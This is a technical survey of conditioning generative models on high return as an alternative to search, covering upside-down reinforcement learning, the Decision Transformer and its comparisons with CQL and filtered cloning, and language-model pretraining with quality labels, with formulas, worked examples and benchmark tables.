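# Conditioning generative models on high return as an alternative to search

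## Asking a model for a high-scoring output instead of searching for one

Conditioning on high return is a way to get good decisions or good text from a model that has only learned to imitate. Each piece of behaviour in the training data carries a score, and the model learns which behaviour usually goes with which score. To use the model, a person inputs a high score and takes the output. Upside-down reinforcement learning, decision transformers and language models pretrained with quality labels all work this way. The more common way to get a high-scoring output is search, which generates or considers several candidates, scores them and keeps the best.

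### Models, trajectories and returns

A generative model has learned a probability distribution over outputs and can draw samples from it. A large language model, for example, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) and produces an answer by drawing one token after another. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) treats the model, for any given prompt, as a single distribution over complete responses, which is the simplest way to think about it. Good and bad answers differ in that distribution only in how likely they are to be drawn.

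Reinforcement learning is machine learning from rewards. In each state, an agent takes an action, receives a numerical reward and moves to the next state, until the episode ends. Its policy maps states to actions or to probabilities of actions. A trajectory is the full sequence of states, actions and rewards in one episode, and the return is the sum of those rewards. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaeger and Geiger, 2023) starts with single-step episodes. A language model's answer to a prompt can be treated as such an episode, with the whole answer as one action and its score as the return.

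Most reinforcement learning systems gather their own data by trial and error. In offline learning, the learner has only a fixed dataset and cannot try an action to see what would happen. The data may come from human operators, an older controller, or, often, a mixture. For actions, this source is called the behaviour policy. More generally, the distribution of behaviour in the data, before any conditioning, is called the base distribution. It can lack behaviour that the learner may need. Jaeger and Geiger give the example of expert drivers who always keep near the centre of the lane, so their recordings don't show how to get back there from the edge. A model that simply imitates the data (behaviour cloning) also reproduces the mediocre episodes as faithfully as the excellent ones.

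### Search and conditioning on four answers

Suppose a model answers a question with A 50% of the time, B 30%, C 15% and D 5%. A scoring rule gives A one point, B two, C three and D four. If we simply sample from the model, it averages 1.75 points per answer and gives D, the best answer, once in twenty draws on average.

A search over all four answers returns D every time. Real models have far too many possible outputs to list, so search usually works on samples. The simplest version, best-of-n, draws n answers, scores them, and returns the top one. It can return D only if D is among the draws. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) gives the exact probability of an output y under best-of-n as $F(y)^n - F^-(y)^n$, where $F(y)$ is the chance that a single draw scores no higher than y, and $F^-(y)$ is the chance that it scores strictly lower. For D this is $1 - 0.95^n$,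 so D is returned 19% of the time with four draws, 64% with twenty, and 92% with fifty. Each use requires n generations and n scorings.

Search over actions often involves no sampling of candidates. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, trains a network to predict the return of each available action and then takes the action with the highest prediction, so it still compares candidates at each decision.

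Conditioning puts the score at the other end of the process. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, set out the training step. For every step of every trajectory, the model receives the state $s_t$ and the return $g$ that the whole trajectory reached, and training raises the probability it gives to the action $a_t$ that the data contain. In symbols, training minimises

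$$-\sum_{\text{trajectories}}\ \sum_{t} \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t, g).$$

This is ordinary supervised learning, the same kind of task as predicting the next word. When the model is used, the return isn't known yet, so the user enters the return they want, called the target return. The model then samples one action, which is not scored. Scores are used earlier, to label the training data.

### The reweighting formula

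With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, this training ends at the true conditional probability of an action given the state and the return. Bayes' rule shows how that probability relates to the base distribution. In a state $s$, there are two ways of writing the probability that action $a$ and return $g$ occur together:

$$P(a \mid s)\,P(g \mid s,a) \;=\; P(g \mid s)\,P(a \mid s,g).$$

Dividing both sides by $P(g \mid s)$ gives the conditioned policy:

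$$P(a \mid s,g) \;=\; P(a \mid s)\;\frac{P(g \mid s,a)}{P(g \mid s)}.$$

Here $P(a \mid s)$ is the base probability, or how often the behaviour policy took this action in this state. $P(g \mid s,a)$ is how often the return $g$ followed that action in that state, and $P(g \mid s)$ is how often it followed from the state across all actions. The fraction exceeds one for actions that lead to the requested return more often than average, so conditioning raises their probability and lowers that of the others. For continuous returns, the formula is the same except that the fraction uses probability densities, as *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes it.

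Suppose a delivery robot took the left corridor on 80% of its recorded runs and the right corridor on 20%, and earned a return of 10 on 10% of the left runs and 60% of the right runs. The overall probability of a return of 10 is then 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.2. If a user asks a model trained on these runs for a return of 10, it picks the left corridor with probability 0.8 × 0.1 / 0.2 = 40% and the right with probability 60%. It picks left this often, even though the right corridor is six times as likely to produce a return of 10, because most of the recorded runs went left. A search that compared the two success rates would always pick the right corridor.

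The base distribution affects the result in two other ways. An action that the behaviour policy never took has a base probability of zero, and it stays at zero whatever return is requested. In a task with many steps, $P(g \mid s,a)$ reflects the returns that the behaviour policy collected after the action, with all its later mistakes. A better policy might have collected quite different returns from the same point.

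### Three ways to condition

The formula above conditions on the return being exactly one number. In the four-answer example each score belongs to a single answer, so a request for 3 always produces C and a request for 4 always produces D. A request for 1 produces A, which is worse than not conditioning at all. Exact conditioning targets the requested return, whether high or low, so the user has to know what number to ask for. Its advantage is that training can use all the data. *Reward-Conditioned Policies* (Kumar, Peng and Levine, 2019) points out that a mediocre trajectory is a perfect demonstration of how to get a mediocre return.

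**A return above a percentile.** The user can instead ask for any return above a cut-off, with the cut-off chosen so that a fixed share of the data passes. C and D together make up the top 20% of the four-answer model's output. They keep their odds of three to one, so conditioning on the top 20% gives C with probability 75% and D with 25%, for an average of 3.25. Someone who kept redrawing from the base model until an answer scored at least 3 would get exactly this distribution, after five draws on average. (A quantilizer, an agent that samples from the top fraction q of a base distribution, ranked by a utility function, has the same form.)

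Current robot systems use a related version that grades single actions by advantage, which is the expected return after the action minus the average expected return from that state. At the company Physical Intelligence, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (*π\*0.6*, 2025) trained a robot policy with the words "Advantage: positive" in the input whenever the estimated advantage exceeded a threshold for the task, and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. When the policy is used, the label is set to positive. The robot made espresso for 13 hours straight, and on some of the hardest tasks the full method more than doubled successes per hour. That method also included fresh practice data and human corrections, so the gains did not come from conditioning alone. Two later robot-learning methods, *DistAL* (2026) and *ROVE* (2026), set the threshold so that 30% of the actions count as positive.

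**An exponential tilt.** A percentile cut treats an output just below the line as worthless and everything above it as equally welcome. The exponential tilt has no line. It multiplies the probability of every output by the exponential of its score and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one:

$$P_\beta(y) \;=\; \frac{P(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}}{\sum_{y'} P(y')\,e^{\beta r(y')}}.$$

Here $r(y)$ is the score and $\beta$ sets how strongly high scores are favored. At $\beta = 0$ the distribution is the same as the base model's. At $\beta = 1$ the four answers have probabilities of about 15%, 24%, 32% and 29%, with an average score of 2.76. At $\beta = 2$ D has 65%, and its probability approaches 100% as $\beta$ grows further.

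| Answer | Score | Base model | Search over all four | Exactly 3 | Top 20% | Tilt by exp(score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 15% |
| B | 2 | 30% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 24% |
| C | 3 | 15% | 0% | 100% | 75% | 32% |
| D | 4 | 5% | 100% | 0% | 25% | 29% |

The exponential tilt is a good choice because it gives the highest average score of any distribution at a given distance from the base model, as *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* explains. Distance here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, over the new distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio of an output's new probability to its old one. Conditioning on the top 20% gives an average score of 3.25 at a divergence of 1.61, while a tilt tuned to the same average needs a divergence of only about 1.14. For the same reason, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses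 the tilt as an idealised stand-in for reinforcement learning that penalises a language model for drifting away from its starting point.

Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, shows that the tilt is a form of conditioning on an invented event, even though it specifies no return. He attaches to each step a yes-or-no variable called optimality, which is "yes" with probability exp(reward), and then conditions on "yes" at every step. A probability cannot exceed one, so the rewards must not exceed zero, but subtracting a constant from them ensures this without changing the result. With 4 subtracted from each score, the invented event has probability 5% for A, 14% for B, 37% for C and 100% for D. Bayes' rule then recovers the tilted probabilities of 15, 24, 32 and 29%.

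Kumar and colleagues show that tilting the distribution of trajectories is equivalent to drawing a target return at random, with high returns favoured exponentially, and then conditioning on exactly that return. The percentile cut can be described the same way, except that it draws its target from the returns above the cutoff in their usual proportions. All three methods therefore keep the data's mix of behaviour within each return and differ only in how often each return comes up.

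These ways of conditioning also differ in their guarantees. *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator* (Frans, Park and colleagues, 2025) proves that multiplying a base policy by any non-negative, non-decreasing function of the advantage gives a policy with at least the same expected return. A threshold or an exponential meets this condition, but a spike at one chosen value, as when a user asks for a score of 1, does not. The theorem also does not cover a policy conditioned on the return of a single recorded trajectory, because that return is partly luck, while the advantage is an expected value.

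If the user of the four-answer model asks for a score of 5, the conditional distribution is undefined, because no answer has that score and the formula divides zero by zero. Brandfonbrener and colleagues exclude this case with a formal requirement called return coverage. Their guarantees hold only if the requested return has positive probability in the data. A neural network given a 5 will still output something, but the training examples do not determine what. The percentile cut and the tilt avoid the problem because both define "high" relative to the outputs that the base model already produces.

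### Where the idea came from

Reward-weighted regression is the oldest related method. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021), in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, trace it to work by Dayan and Hinton in 1997 and by Peters and Schaal in 2007. It imitates past actions, giving more weight to those that earned more reward, then gathers new data and repeats. One round on the four answers, with the raw scores as weights, gives 29, 34, 26 and 11%. Control as inference, the framework behind Levine's optimality variable, developed alongside it in papers by Todorov, Toussaint, Ziebart and Kappen. Both approaches build the preference for high returns into the policy. In 2019 Schmidhuber, in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, instead made the desired reward an input, a command of the form "get so much reward within so much time", and Kumar and colleagues independently arrived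 at nearly the same algorithm. This meant that the amount of reward to ask for could be chosen when using the policy instead of during training. The Decision Transformer adopted this approach in 2021.

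## Policies that take the desired return as an input

In upside-down reinforcement learning, a network takes a state, a desired return and the number of steps in which to collect that return, and outputs a probability for each action. The method is called "upside-down" because the return is an input, whereas a Q-learning network predicts the return from a state and an action. Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents Using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, turned Schmidhuber's proposal into a working algorithm and ran the first experiments.

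Upside-down reinforcement learning trains a policy by supervised learning, which went against the accepted view. Barto and Dietterich had asked in 2004 whether a reinforcement learning problem could be turned entirely into a supervised one, and had concluded, "In general, there is no way to do this." Supervised learning needs the right answer to every training example, but a reward only grades the action the agent took. Upside-down reinforcement learning gets around this by treating every episode as a correct demonstration of how to get the return it got, a point Kumar and colleagues also made.

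### Commands and hindsight labels

Srivastava and colleagues call the network the behaviour function and define it as

$$B(a, s, d^r, d^h) \;=\; P(A = a \mid S = s,\ R_{d^h} = d^r).$$

Here $d^r$ is the desired return, $d^h$ is the desired horizon (the number of steps allowed), and $R_{d^h}$ is the reward that the agent collects over those steps. This is the conditioned policy from Bayes' rule with a horizon added. With few states and actions, counting is enough to compute it. Among the recorded stretches of behaviour that start in state $s$, last $d^h$ steps and earn exactly $d^r$, the fraction that begin with action $a$ is the policy's probability of $a$.

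Their small example shows why the deadline matters. In state $s_0$, action $a_1$ earns 2 points and leads to a state where the only action loses 1 point and ends the episode. Action $a_2$ earns 1 point and ends the episode immediately. The correct action for the command "1 point in one step" is $a_2$, and for "1 point in two steps" it is $a_1$, which earns 2 − 1 = 1 point in total. Without the deadline, the two commands would be identical, and the policy would mix the two actions.

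Counting fails when states are continuous, because hardly any recorded stretch matches the query exactly. A neural network instead learns the same probabilities and interpolates between examples. To make a training example, the algorithm picks two moments in a past episode, adds up the reward between them and counts the steps. Those two numbers become the command, and the action at the earlier moment becomes the target output. This is called hindsight labelling because the command is assigned after the episode.

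Every pair of moments in a recording yields an example, so by Schmidhuber's calculation a single run of 1,000 steps contains roughly half a million. Srivastava and colleagues used far fewer, keeping only stretches that run to the end of the episode, because their tasks are scored on the total reward up to that point. The network then has fewer kinds of command to learn.

Schmidhuber also describes a looser command, "more than this much reward". To train the network to follow it, one labels an action with half, three quarters or seven eighths of the reward that followed, and switches on an extra input that means "more than". The network then learns what people or agents did when they earned more than a given reward, which is closer to conditioning on a threshold than on an exact return.

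In practice, the command tended to have little effect on the networks' output. A network can greatly reduce its training error by predicting the usual action in each state, which it can do with the command's weights close to zero. Srivastava and colleagues got very inconsistent results when they simply concatenated the command with the state. They had more success with architectures that multiply the state's features by the command, so that changing the command changes the output more or less automatically.

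### How the loop raises its own requests

The training step alone has no preference for high returns. The improvement comes from a loop around it:

1. The agent takes random actions for a few episodes and stores them in a buffer.
2. Supervised training fits the behaviour function to the buffer, which holds only the best episodes so far, up to a fixed number.
3. The algorithm takes a few of the highest-return episodes and computes their mean length, their mean return $M$ and the standard deviation $S$ of their returns. The next commands use the mean length as the horizon and a return drawn at random between $M$ and $M + S$.
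4. The agent runs new episodes under these commands. After each step, the algorithm subtracts the reward received from the desired return and subtracts one from the horizon.
5. The new episodes go into the buffer with their true returns, and the loop goes back to step 2.

Suppose the best episodes lasted 200 steps on average and returned 100 points, with a standard deviation of 15. The next commands then ask for 100 to 115 points in 200 steps. Many of the new episodes fall short, and the buffer drops them or stores them with the return they actually earned. A few do better than any earlier episode, through luck or because the network has generalised correctly, and those raise $M$ for the next round. The method therefore favours high returns in two places: the rule for which episodes stay in the buffer and the rule for choosing the next commands. One drawback is that the finished agent may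 not follow a command for a low return, because the buffer no longer holds the episodes that would have taught it to.

Subtracting rewards from the target return can cause problems when they are negative, because each penalty raises the remaining target. On one task, repeated penalties pushed the target above any return the agent could still achieve, so Srivastava and colleagues capped it during evaluation.

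The experiments covered four simulated tasks, with 20 runs per algorithm and settings tuned separately for each task. On LunarLander, where a spacecraft has to touch down on a pad, the method solved the task about as well as the Q-learning baseline, but it learned more slowly than a standard actor-critic method (one that trains a policy and a value estimate together) and reached a lower final return. On TakeCover, a fireball-dodging game played from screen images, it beat both comfortably. On Swimmer, it beat two of three baselines and tied with the third. On a task of balancing a double pendulum, it learned much more slowly than every baseline, and some runs did not solve the task within the step limit. The paper describes these tasks as solved problems, so the results show that the approach can work but give little evidence of how well it would do on harder ones.

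A second experiment withheld all rewards until the last step of the episode. The baselines became unstable, slowed down badly or failed. Upside-down reinforcement learning kept most of its performance and did better than before on the pendulum, because a command refers to the total reward over the remaining steps, and delaying the rewards does not change the episode's total. Srivastava and colleagues also checked whether their agents used the command or had just learned one good policy. On LunarLander, the requested and obtained returns had a correlation of about 0.98, although some agents could not produce very low returns on request.

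Kumar and colleagues' reward-conditioned policies don't use an explicit horizon, and one version conditions on an estimated advantage instead of the return. Srivastava and colleagues point to a flaw in the return version. Training pairs each step with the reward still to come, but in use the algorithm sets a target at the start of the episode and keeps it fixed. If every step earns one point, states near the end of an episode appear with only small targets in training but with a large one in use. The network then has to respond to combinations of state and target that were absent from its training. Subtracting each reward from the target as it arrives avoids this mismatch.

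### Decision Transformer

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, carried the idea over to offline data and to the transformer, the network architecture behind large language models. Their model treats an episode as a sequence to continue, much as a language model continues a text. Each step contributes three tokens: the return-to-go, the state and the action. The return-to-go is the reward still to be collected from the present step to the end of the episode,

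$$\hat R_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} r_{t'},$$

and the sequence reads

$$\hat R_1, s_1, a_1,\ \hat R_2, s_2, a_2,\ \ldots,\ \hat R_T, s_T, a_T.$$

The order is important. The return-to-go and the state stand before the action, so the model can use both when it predicts what to do. A small learned layer converts each token into a vector, and another learned vector marks the time step. The model processes the last $K$ steps, which makes $3K$ tokens, and its attention mechanism lets the prediction at each position draw on any earlier position in that window. For discrete actions, such as the buttons in a video game, training minimises

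$$-\sum_t \log \pi\big(a_t \mid \hat R_{t-K+1}, s_{t-K+1}, a_{t-K+1}, \ldots, \hat R_t, s_t\big).$$

This is the loss of return-conditioned imitation, except that the model conditions on a window of history instead of the current state, and on the return still to come instead of the whole episode's return. Chen and colleagues also trained the model to predict states and returns, but saw no improvement.

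For continuous actions, such as the forces on a robot's joints, the model was trained with squared error. It therefore outputs the average of the actions in the data for a given input instead of sampling one. Schmidhuber had already described how averaging can fail. If an agent can pass an obstacle on the left (action 0.0) or on the right (action 1.0), and both have worked equally often, the model outputs 0.5 and the agent hits the obstacle.

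In use, a person supplies the target return and the environment supplies the starting state. The model outputs an action, the environment returns a reward $r_t$ and a new state, and the program computes the next target:

$$\hat R_{t+1} = \hat R_t - r_t.$$

Chen and colleagues illustrate the setup with routes through a graph, where each step earns a reward of −1 until the agent reaches its goal. If the goal is three steps away and the user asks for −3, the target becomes −3 − (−1) = −2 after the first step, then −1, and 0 on arrival. As long as the agent wastes no steps, its history looks exactly like the start of a recorded episode that reached the target. After a wasted step, the agent can no longer meet the target, which reaches 0 with one step still to go. They trained the model only on random walks, and it produced shortest paths once they biased the generated returns towards the highest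 possible values.

The method differs from its 2019 predecessors mainly in its window of history. When Chen and colleagues cut the window to a single step on four Atari games, the score fell from 267.5 to 73.9 on Breakout and from 106.1 to 2.5 on Pong. The drop is surprising at first, since each input already contained several stacked video frames and the current state should in theory be enough. The researchers hypothesize that the data come from many different policies and that the history helps the model identify which one it is continuing.

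### The results of 2021

Chen and colleagues mainly compared their method with Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), then a leading offline method. On Atari, they used 1% of the transitions recorded while an earlier agent was learning to play, or 500,000 of 50 million. Atari scores are scaled so that 0 is random play and 100 is a professional gamer. For robot control, they used D4RL, a collection of standard offline datasets, with three simulated walking robots called HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker. Each robot has a "medium" dataset from a half-trained policy, a "medium-replay" dataset of everything that policy did while learning, and a "medium-expert" dataset that adds expert behaviour to the medium data. On these tasks, a score of 100 means expert level.

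| Test | Decision Transformer | CQL | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 | 211.1 | 138.9 |
| Qbert | 15.4 | 104.2 | 17.3 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 111.9 | 85.2 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| D4RL, average of nine datasets | 74.7 | 63.9 | 46.4 |
| Key-to-Door, 1,000 random episodes | 71.8% | 13.1% | 1.4% |
| Key-to-Door, 10,000 random episodes | 94.6% | 13.3% | 1.6% |

The Atari results are mixed. The Decision Transformer beat CQL by 56 points on Breakout, but its score comes from three runs with a reported spread of 97.5. On Qbert, CQL scored nearly seven times as high as the Decision Transformer, which also scored slightly below plain imitation.

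The D4RL average leaves out a fourth robot, Reacher, which Chen and colleagues added. The Decision Transformer averaged 74.7 against 63.9 for CQL, but its lead is uneven. It was ahead on five of the nine datasets, and two of those, the medium-replay data for Hopper and Walker, supply about three quarters of the total margin. Chen and colleagues took the CQL scores from the paper that introduced CQL instead of running it again on these datasets, which turned out to affect the comparison.

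Key-to-Door is a small grid world with a long gap between cause and effect. The agent starts in a room with a key, passes through an empty room, and then reaches a room with a door. It gets one point for reaching the door, but only if it picked up the key. The Decision Transformer was trained on 10,000 episodes of random behaviour, of which about 310 (3.1%) succeeded. Given a target return of 1, it reproduced what those successes had in common and succeeded in 94.6% of its attempts. CQL managed 13.3%, because it has to pass the value of the key back through every step in the empty room. Imitating only the successful episodes worked as well as the Decision Transformer, at 95.1%, so the result is stronger evidence for using hindsight about returns than for using a transformer.

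### Why it might not need pessimism

CQL gets the "conservative" in its name from a correction that offline Q-learning needs and the Decision Transformer does without. Q-learning trains its value estimates on a target built from other estimates. The value of an action should equal the reward it earned plus the highest value available in the next state:

$$Q(s,a) \;\leftarrow\; r + \max_{a'} Q(s', a').$$

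This is a form of dynamic programming, which computes the value of each situation from the values of the situations that can follow it. With offline data, taking the maximum over actions can select an overestimate. Suppose the data show only one action in state $s'$, worth 10, and the network estimates that an untried action is worth 12 when it is really worth 5. The maximum is then 12, and the error enters the target for the previous state, and from there the one before it. An agent that could act would try the action, get 5 and correct its estimate, but an offline learner can't try it.

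CQL therefore adds a penalty to its training loss. *Emergency Preemption Without Online Exploration (2026)*, an application of the Decision Transformer to giving emergency vehicles priority, writes the penalty as

$$\alpha\; \mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\beta}\, Q(s,a)\Big],$$

where $\pi_\beta$ is the behaviour policy and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The first term is close to the highest value in the state, whatever action it belongs to, and the second is the average value of the actions in the data. Minimising the difference pushes down the values of actions that the data don't contain. Researchers call this pessimism, since the learner assumes the worst about what it hasn't tried.

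Chen and colleagues conjecture that the Decision Transformer doesn't need value pessimism or behaviour regularisation because it doesn't optimise against a learned value function. Such optimisation favours actions whose value the function overestimates. The Decision Transformer has no value estimates, and its training raises the probability only of actions in the dataset, so nothing in training directly makes an untried action more likely.

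The argument is sound within its limits, but the 2021 experiments don't test it in isolation, because they compare whole systems that differ in architecture, loss and input. CQL's failure on Key-to-Door also has a different cause. Value propagates slowly through many steps, and pessimism would not fix that. Filtered imitation never optimises a learned value either, so if avoiding that step is what matters, this much simpler method should do equally well.

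### Comparisons since 2021

In *When should we prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Bhargava, Chitnis and colleagues at Meta AI (2023) trained the Decision Transformer, CQL and behaviour cloning on the same nine D4RL datasets, with five runs each. When rewards arrived at every step, CQL averaged 83.6 and the Decision Transformer 77.5, so the headline D4RL result from 2021 did not hold when CQL was rerun. The Decision Transformer scored about the same as it had in 2021, but CQL's average on the medium-replay datasets rose from 40.5 in the 2021 table to 78.4.

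The Decision Transformer still had an advantage when rewards were delayed. When Bhargava and colleagues moved each episode's total reward to its last step and retrained every method, CQL lost half its score and the Decision Transformer lost one point. Results were similar on Robomimic, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, using low-quality data generated by a partly trained agent. With rewards only at the end, the Decision Transformer succeeded in 88% of attempts, behaviour cloning in 57% and CQL in 30%. On these tasks, it also beat CQL with rewards at every step, by 90% to 35%.

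They then varied the data, again with rewards at every step. CQL learned faster from the best few per cent of episodes and peaked with about 5% of the dataset, while the Decision Transformer needed about 20%. Adding poorer episodes sometimes hurt CQL but never hurt the Decision Transformer, because the return label lets the model distinguish good episodes from bad ones. On Atari, five times as much data multiplied the Decision Transformer's average score by 2.5. They still recommended CQL for highly random environments with poor data, where return conditioning remains weak even with more data.

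Their comparison left out an obvious candidate, filtered behaviour cloning, which discards the weaker episodes and trains a small ordinary network to imitate the rest. Omori, Dong and Ross (2025) added it in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* They kept the successful episodes when rewards were yes-or-no, and the top 10% by return on D4RL. In 2019, Schmidhuber had suggested a very similar last step for upside-down reinforcement learning, in which a compact network without command inputs learns to imitate the successful episodes.

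The following averages all refer to the same nine D4RL datasets.

| Comparison | Rewards arrive | Decision Transformer | CQL | Behaviour cloning | Filtered behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, 2021 | at every step | 74.7 | 63.9 | 46.4 | – |
| Bhargava and colleagues, 2023 | at every step | 77.5 | 83.6 | 38.7 | – |
| Bhargava and colleagues, 2023 | at the end | 76.6 | 40.8 | 38.7 | – |
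| Omori and colleagues, 2025 | at the end | 75.4 | 40.8 | 38.7 | 78.2 |

Filtered cloning beat the Decision Transformer on seven of the nine D4RL datasets, and by 89% to 86% on the two Robomimic tasks. It trained in about a third of the time with about half the parameters. However, the D4RL averages differ by only 2.8 points, with a spread of around 6 between runs, and most of the difference comes from one dataset (medium-replay for Hopper, where filtered cloning led by 93.5 to 71.6). The safer reading is that the two methods tie, which still counts against the Decision Transformer because it is more complicated.

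Omori and colleagues explain the tie with a thought experiment. If the state contains everything relevant, a Decision Transformer without the return-to-go is behaviour cloning with a larger network. In a task where episodes either succeed or fail, restoring the return-to-go adds one bit per episode, indicating whether it was good or bad. Filtering the data uses the same bit, so the transformer has no further information in its input to exploit.

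Training the Decision Transformer on only the filtered data lowered its D4RL average to 72.9, which favours the original design, since the model had apparently been learning something from the weaker episodes. This fits the 2021 Atari results, where data were scarce and imitating only the top share of episodes did badly on most games. Filtering loses little when good episodes are plentiful, but when they are scarce, the model may still learn how the game works from the mediocre ones.

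Their experiments cover only part of the question in their title. They tested tasks with delayed rewards whose inputs are measurements such as joint angles, and they limit their challenge to robotic tasks of that sort. For tasks with rewards at every step, they rely on earlier studies, but the Robomimic results of Bhargava and colleagues favor the Decision Transformer there, at least over CQL. Neither group ran filtered cloning on Robomimic with rewards at every step. The case against the Decision Transformer is therefore strong when rewards are delayed and data is plentiful, but otherwise it rests mostly on earlier studies.

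### Online Decision Transformer and the variants of 2026

The original Decision Transformer, from 2021, learns only from a fixed dataset. Online Decision Transformer, which Zheng, Zhang and Grover introduced in 2022, pretrains a model on such a dataset, then adapts it through a limited amount of new interaction with the environment. This in effect restores the part of upside-down reinforcement learning that the original had dropped, because the agent can again learn from the results of its own actions.

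The Decision Transformer now serves as a baseline for newer methods. In *DT-JEPA*, Ni, Ni and colleagues (2026) report scores for it that average 75.6 on the nine datasets above, about the level of the 2021 original. A variant called QT, which adds estimated action values to the training of a Decision Transformer, averages 86.7, and their own method averages 87.8. The small gap between QT and their method means little, because the team has a method to promote and that method also uses new interaction. The gap between QT and the purely return-conditioned model is harder to dismiss. Omori and colleagues, who had no stake in QT, also single it out as a variant that consistently beats both the standard Decision Transformer and the classical methods on D4RL.

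Ni and colleagues object to using the return as an input. Very different futures can have nearly the same return, so it gives the model little information about what should happen next. Conditioning on return also ties training to one reward function and rules out recordings without reward labels. Their model instead uses the history to predict a compressed description of the coming steps, and conditions on that. On tasks with new reward functions, a Decision Transformer conditioned on return-to-go averaged 66.6, and their version without value estimates averaged 80.4. Adding value estimates raised that to 87.3. This test is hard for return conditioning, because there is no reason to expect a model trained on returns from one reward function to do well on another.

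Other work keeps the return but simplifies how it enters the model. The original Decision Transformer takes a return-to-go for every step in the window, although the earlier values can be computed from the latest one and the rewards received in between. *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer (2026)* removes these redundant values. The paper reports that the shorter input takes less compute and scores substantially higher on D4RL, and that the model's attention better matches a process in which the current state is what matters. This agrees with Omori and colleagues' suspicion that long histories add little on such tasks, but leaves open whether the same is true of Atari, where a one-step window greatly reduced performance.

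The method is now standard enough to appear in textbooks. Bista's *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers sequence models alongside offline learning. Research papers mostly use the method as a baseline. *DecisionLLM* (2026), which makes decisions with a language model, claims best-case leads of 82 points over the Decision Transformer on a D4RL maze task and 45 points over other offline methods. The emergency-vehicle work still uses it as the main method, on the grounds that plain imitation averages over good and bad data and cannot aim for the good.

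*Trust Guided Decision Transformer (2026)* also brings back value estimates, using a critic to select among several candidate continuations of an episode. The critic is a separate network that estimates how good each candidate is. This adds search to a model whose appeal was that it did not need it. Picking the candidate with the highest estimate also favours candidates whose estimates are too high, a risk that Chen and colleagues thought they had avoided. The method therefore adds a reliability filter. Its experiments on D4RL hold the model, the critic and the candidates fixed to test whether the filter improves on selection by the critic alone.

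## Language models trained with quality and reward tokens

A language model can take a desired score as input, much as a Decision Transformer takes a target return. In conditional pretraining, a program scores each piece of the training text and puts a label, called a control token, in front of it, such as "good" or "bad". The model then trains as usual by predicting the next token, with the labels as part of the text. To get good text from the trained model, the user begins the prompt with the "good" label.

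In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak, Shi and colleagues compared this method with ordinary pretraining and with four other ways of using the same scores. Their models had only 124 million parameters, but they trained each one from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens.

### Scoring and labelling the text

The experiments targeted three faults. For offensive language, the classifier Detoxify estimated the probability that each sentence was toxic. For leaks of personal information, the tool Scrubadub counted the names, addresses, phone numbers and similar details in each sentence. For badly formatted Python code, a style checker counted how many times each line violated PEP8, Python's style guide.

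A threshold turned these scores into labels. A sentence counted as good if Detoxify gave it a toxicity probability of at most 0.00056. In the other two tasks, any detected violation made a segment bad. "Good" therefore means only free of one particular fault, so a dull or false sentence can easily be labeled good.

Suppose a forum post has three sentences and the second is an insult. The model trains on the sequence good, first sentence, bad, second sentence, good, third sentence. For a document with segments $x^1, \ldots, x^n$ and labels $c^1, \ldots, c^n$, training maximises

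$$\log \pi(c^1, x^1, c^2, x^2, \ldots, c^n, x^n), \qquad c^i = \begin{cases}\text{good} & \text{if } R(x^i) \ge t\\ \text{bad} & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $R$ is the score (the negative of the toxicity or of the violation rate) and $t$ is the threshold. A request for "good" thus conditions on a score above a cut-off.

The model also learns to predict the labels, so during generation it might produce a "bad" token and then a sentence to match. Korbak and colleagues prevented this by setting the probability of "bad" to zero. They also left about 1% of sentences unlabelled so that the model would have some training on ordinary text without labels.

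Earlier work had usually put one label on a whole document. Labelling each sentence or line worked substantially better. A plausible reason is that when a long thread is harmless except for one insult, a single label for the document is wrong for most of its sentences. Sentence labels also give the model examples of decent sentences that follow offensive ones, which helps when a user writes something offensive.

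### What the labels achieved

Ordinary pretraining produced text with an average toxicity score of 0.0141. Conditional training lowered the average to 0.0011, a reduction of more than 90%. The score was still falling when training ended, so more data would probably have lowered it further. The same programs labelled the training text and graded the output, so these scores would not reflect faults that the programs miss.

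| Method | Treatment of low-scoring text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional training | Keeps it, labelled "bad" | Large reductions, with the best or joint-best trade-off against capability on all three tasks |
| Filtering | Drops documents with a low average score and repeats the rest | Fewest style violations, but the largest loss of capability on two of the three tasks |
| Unlikelihood training | Lowers the probability of each token in it | Large reduction in toxicity, small reductions elsewhere |
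| Reward-weighted regression | Gives it less weight in training | Small reductions and a considerable loss of capability |
| Advantage-weighted regression | Gives it less weight, relative to an expected score | Much the same as reward-weighted regression |

The two weighting methods gave weak results because they can leave bad examples with substantial weight. In the toxicity experiment, reward-weighted regression multiplied each sentence's training signal by the exponential of its score, which runs from −1 for certainly toxic to 0 for certainly harmless. A certainly toxic sentence still had 37% of the weight of a harmless one, so the model continued to imitate it. Labels can separate the two kinds of sentence completely, even when their scores are close.

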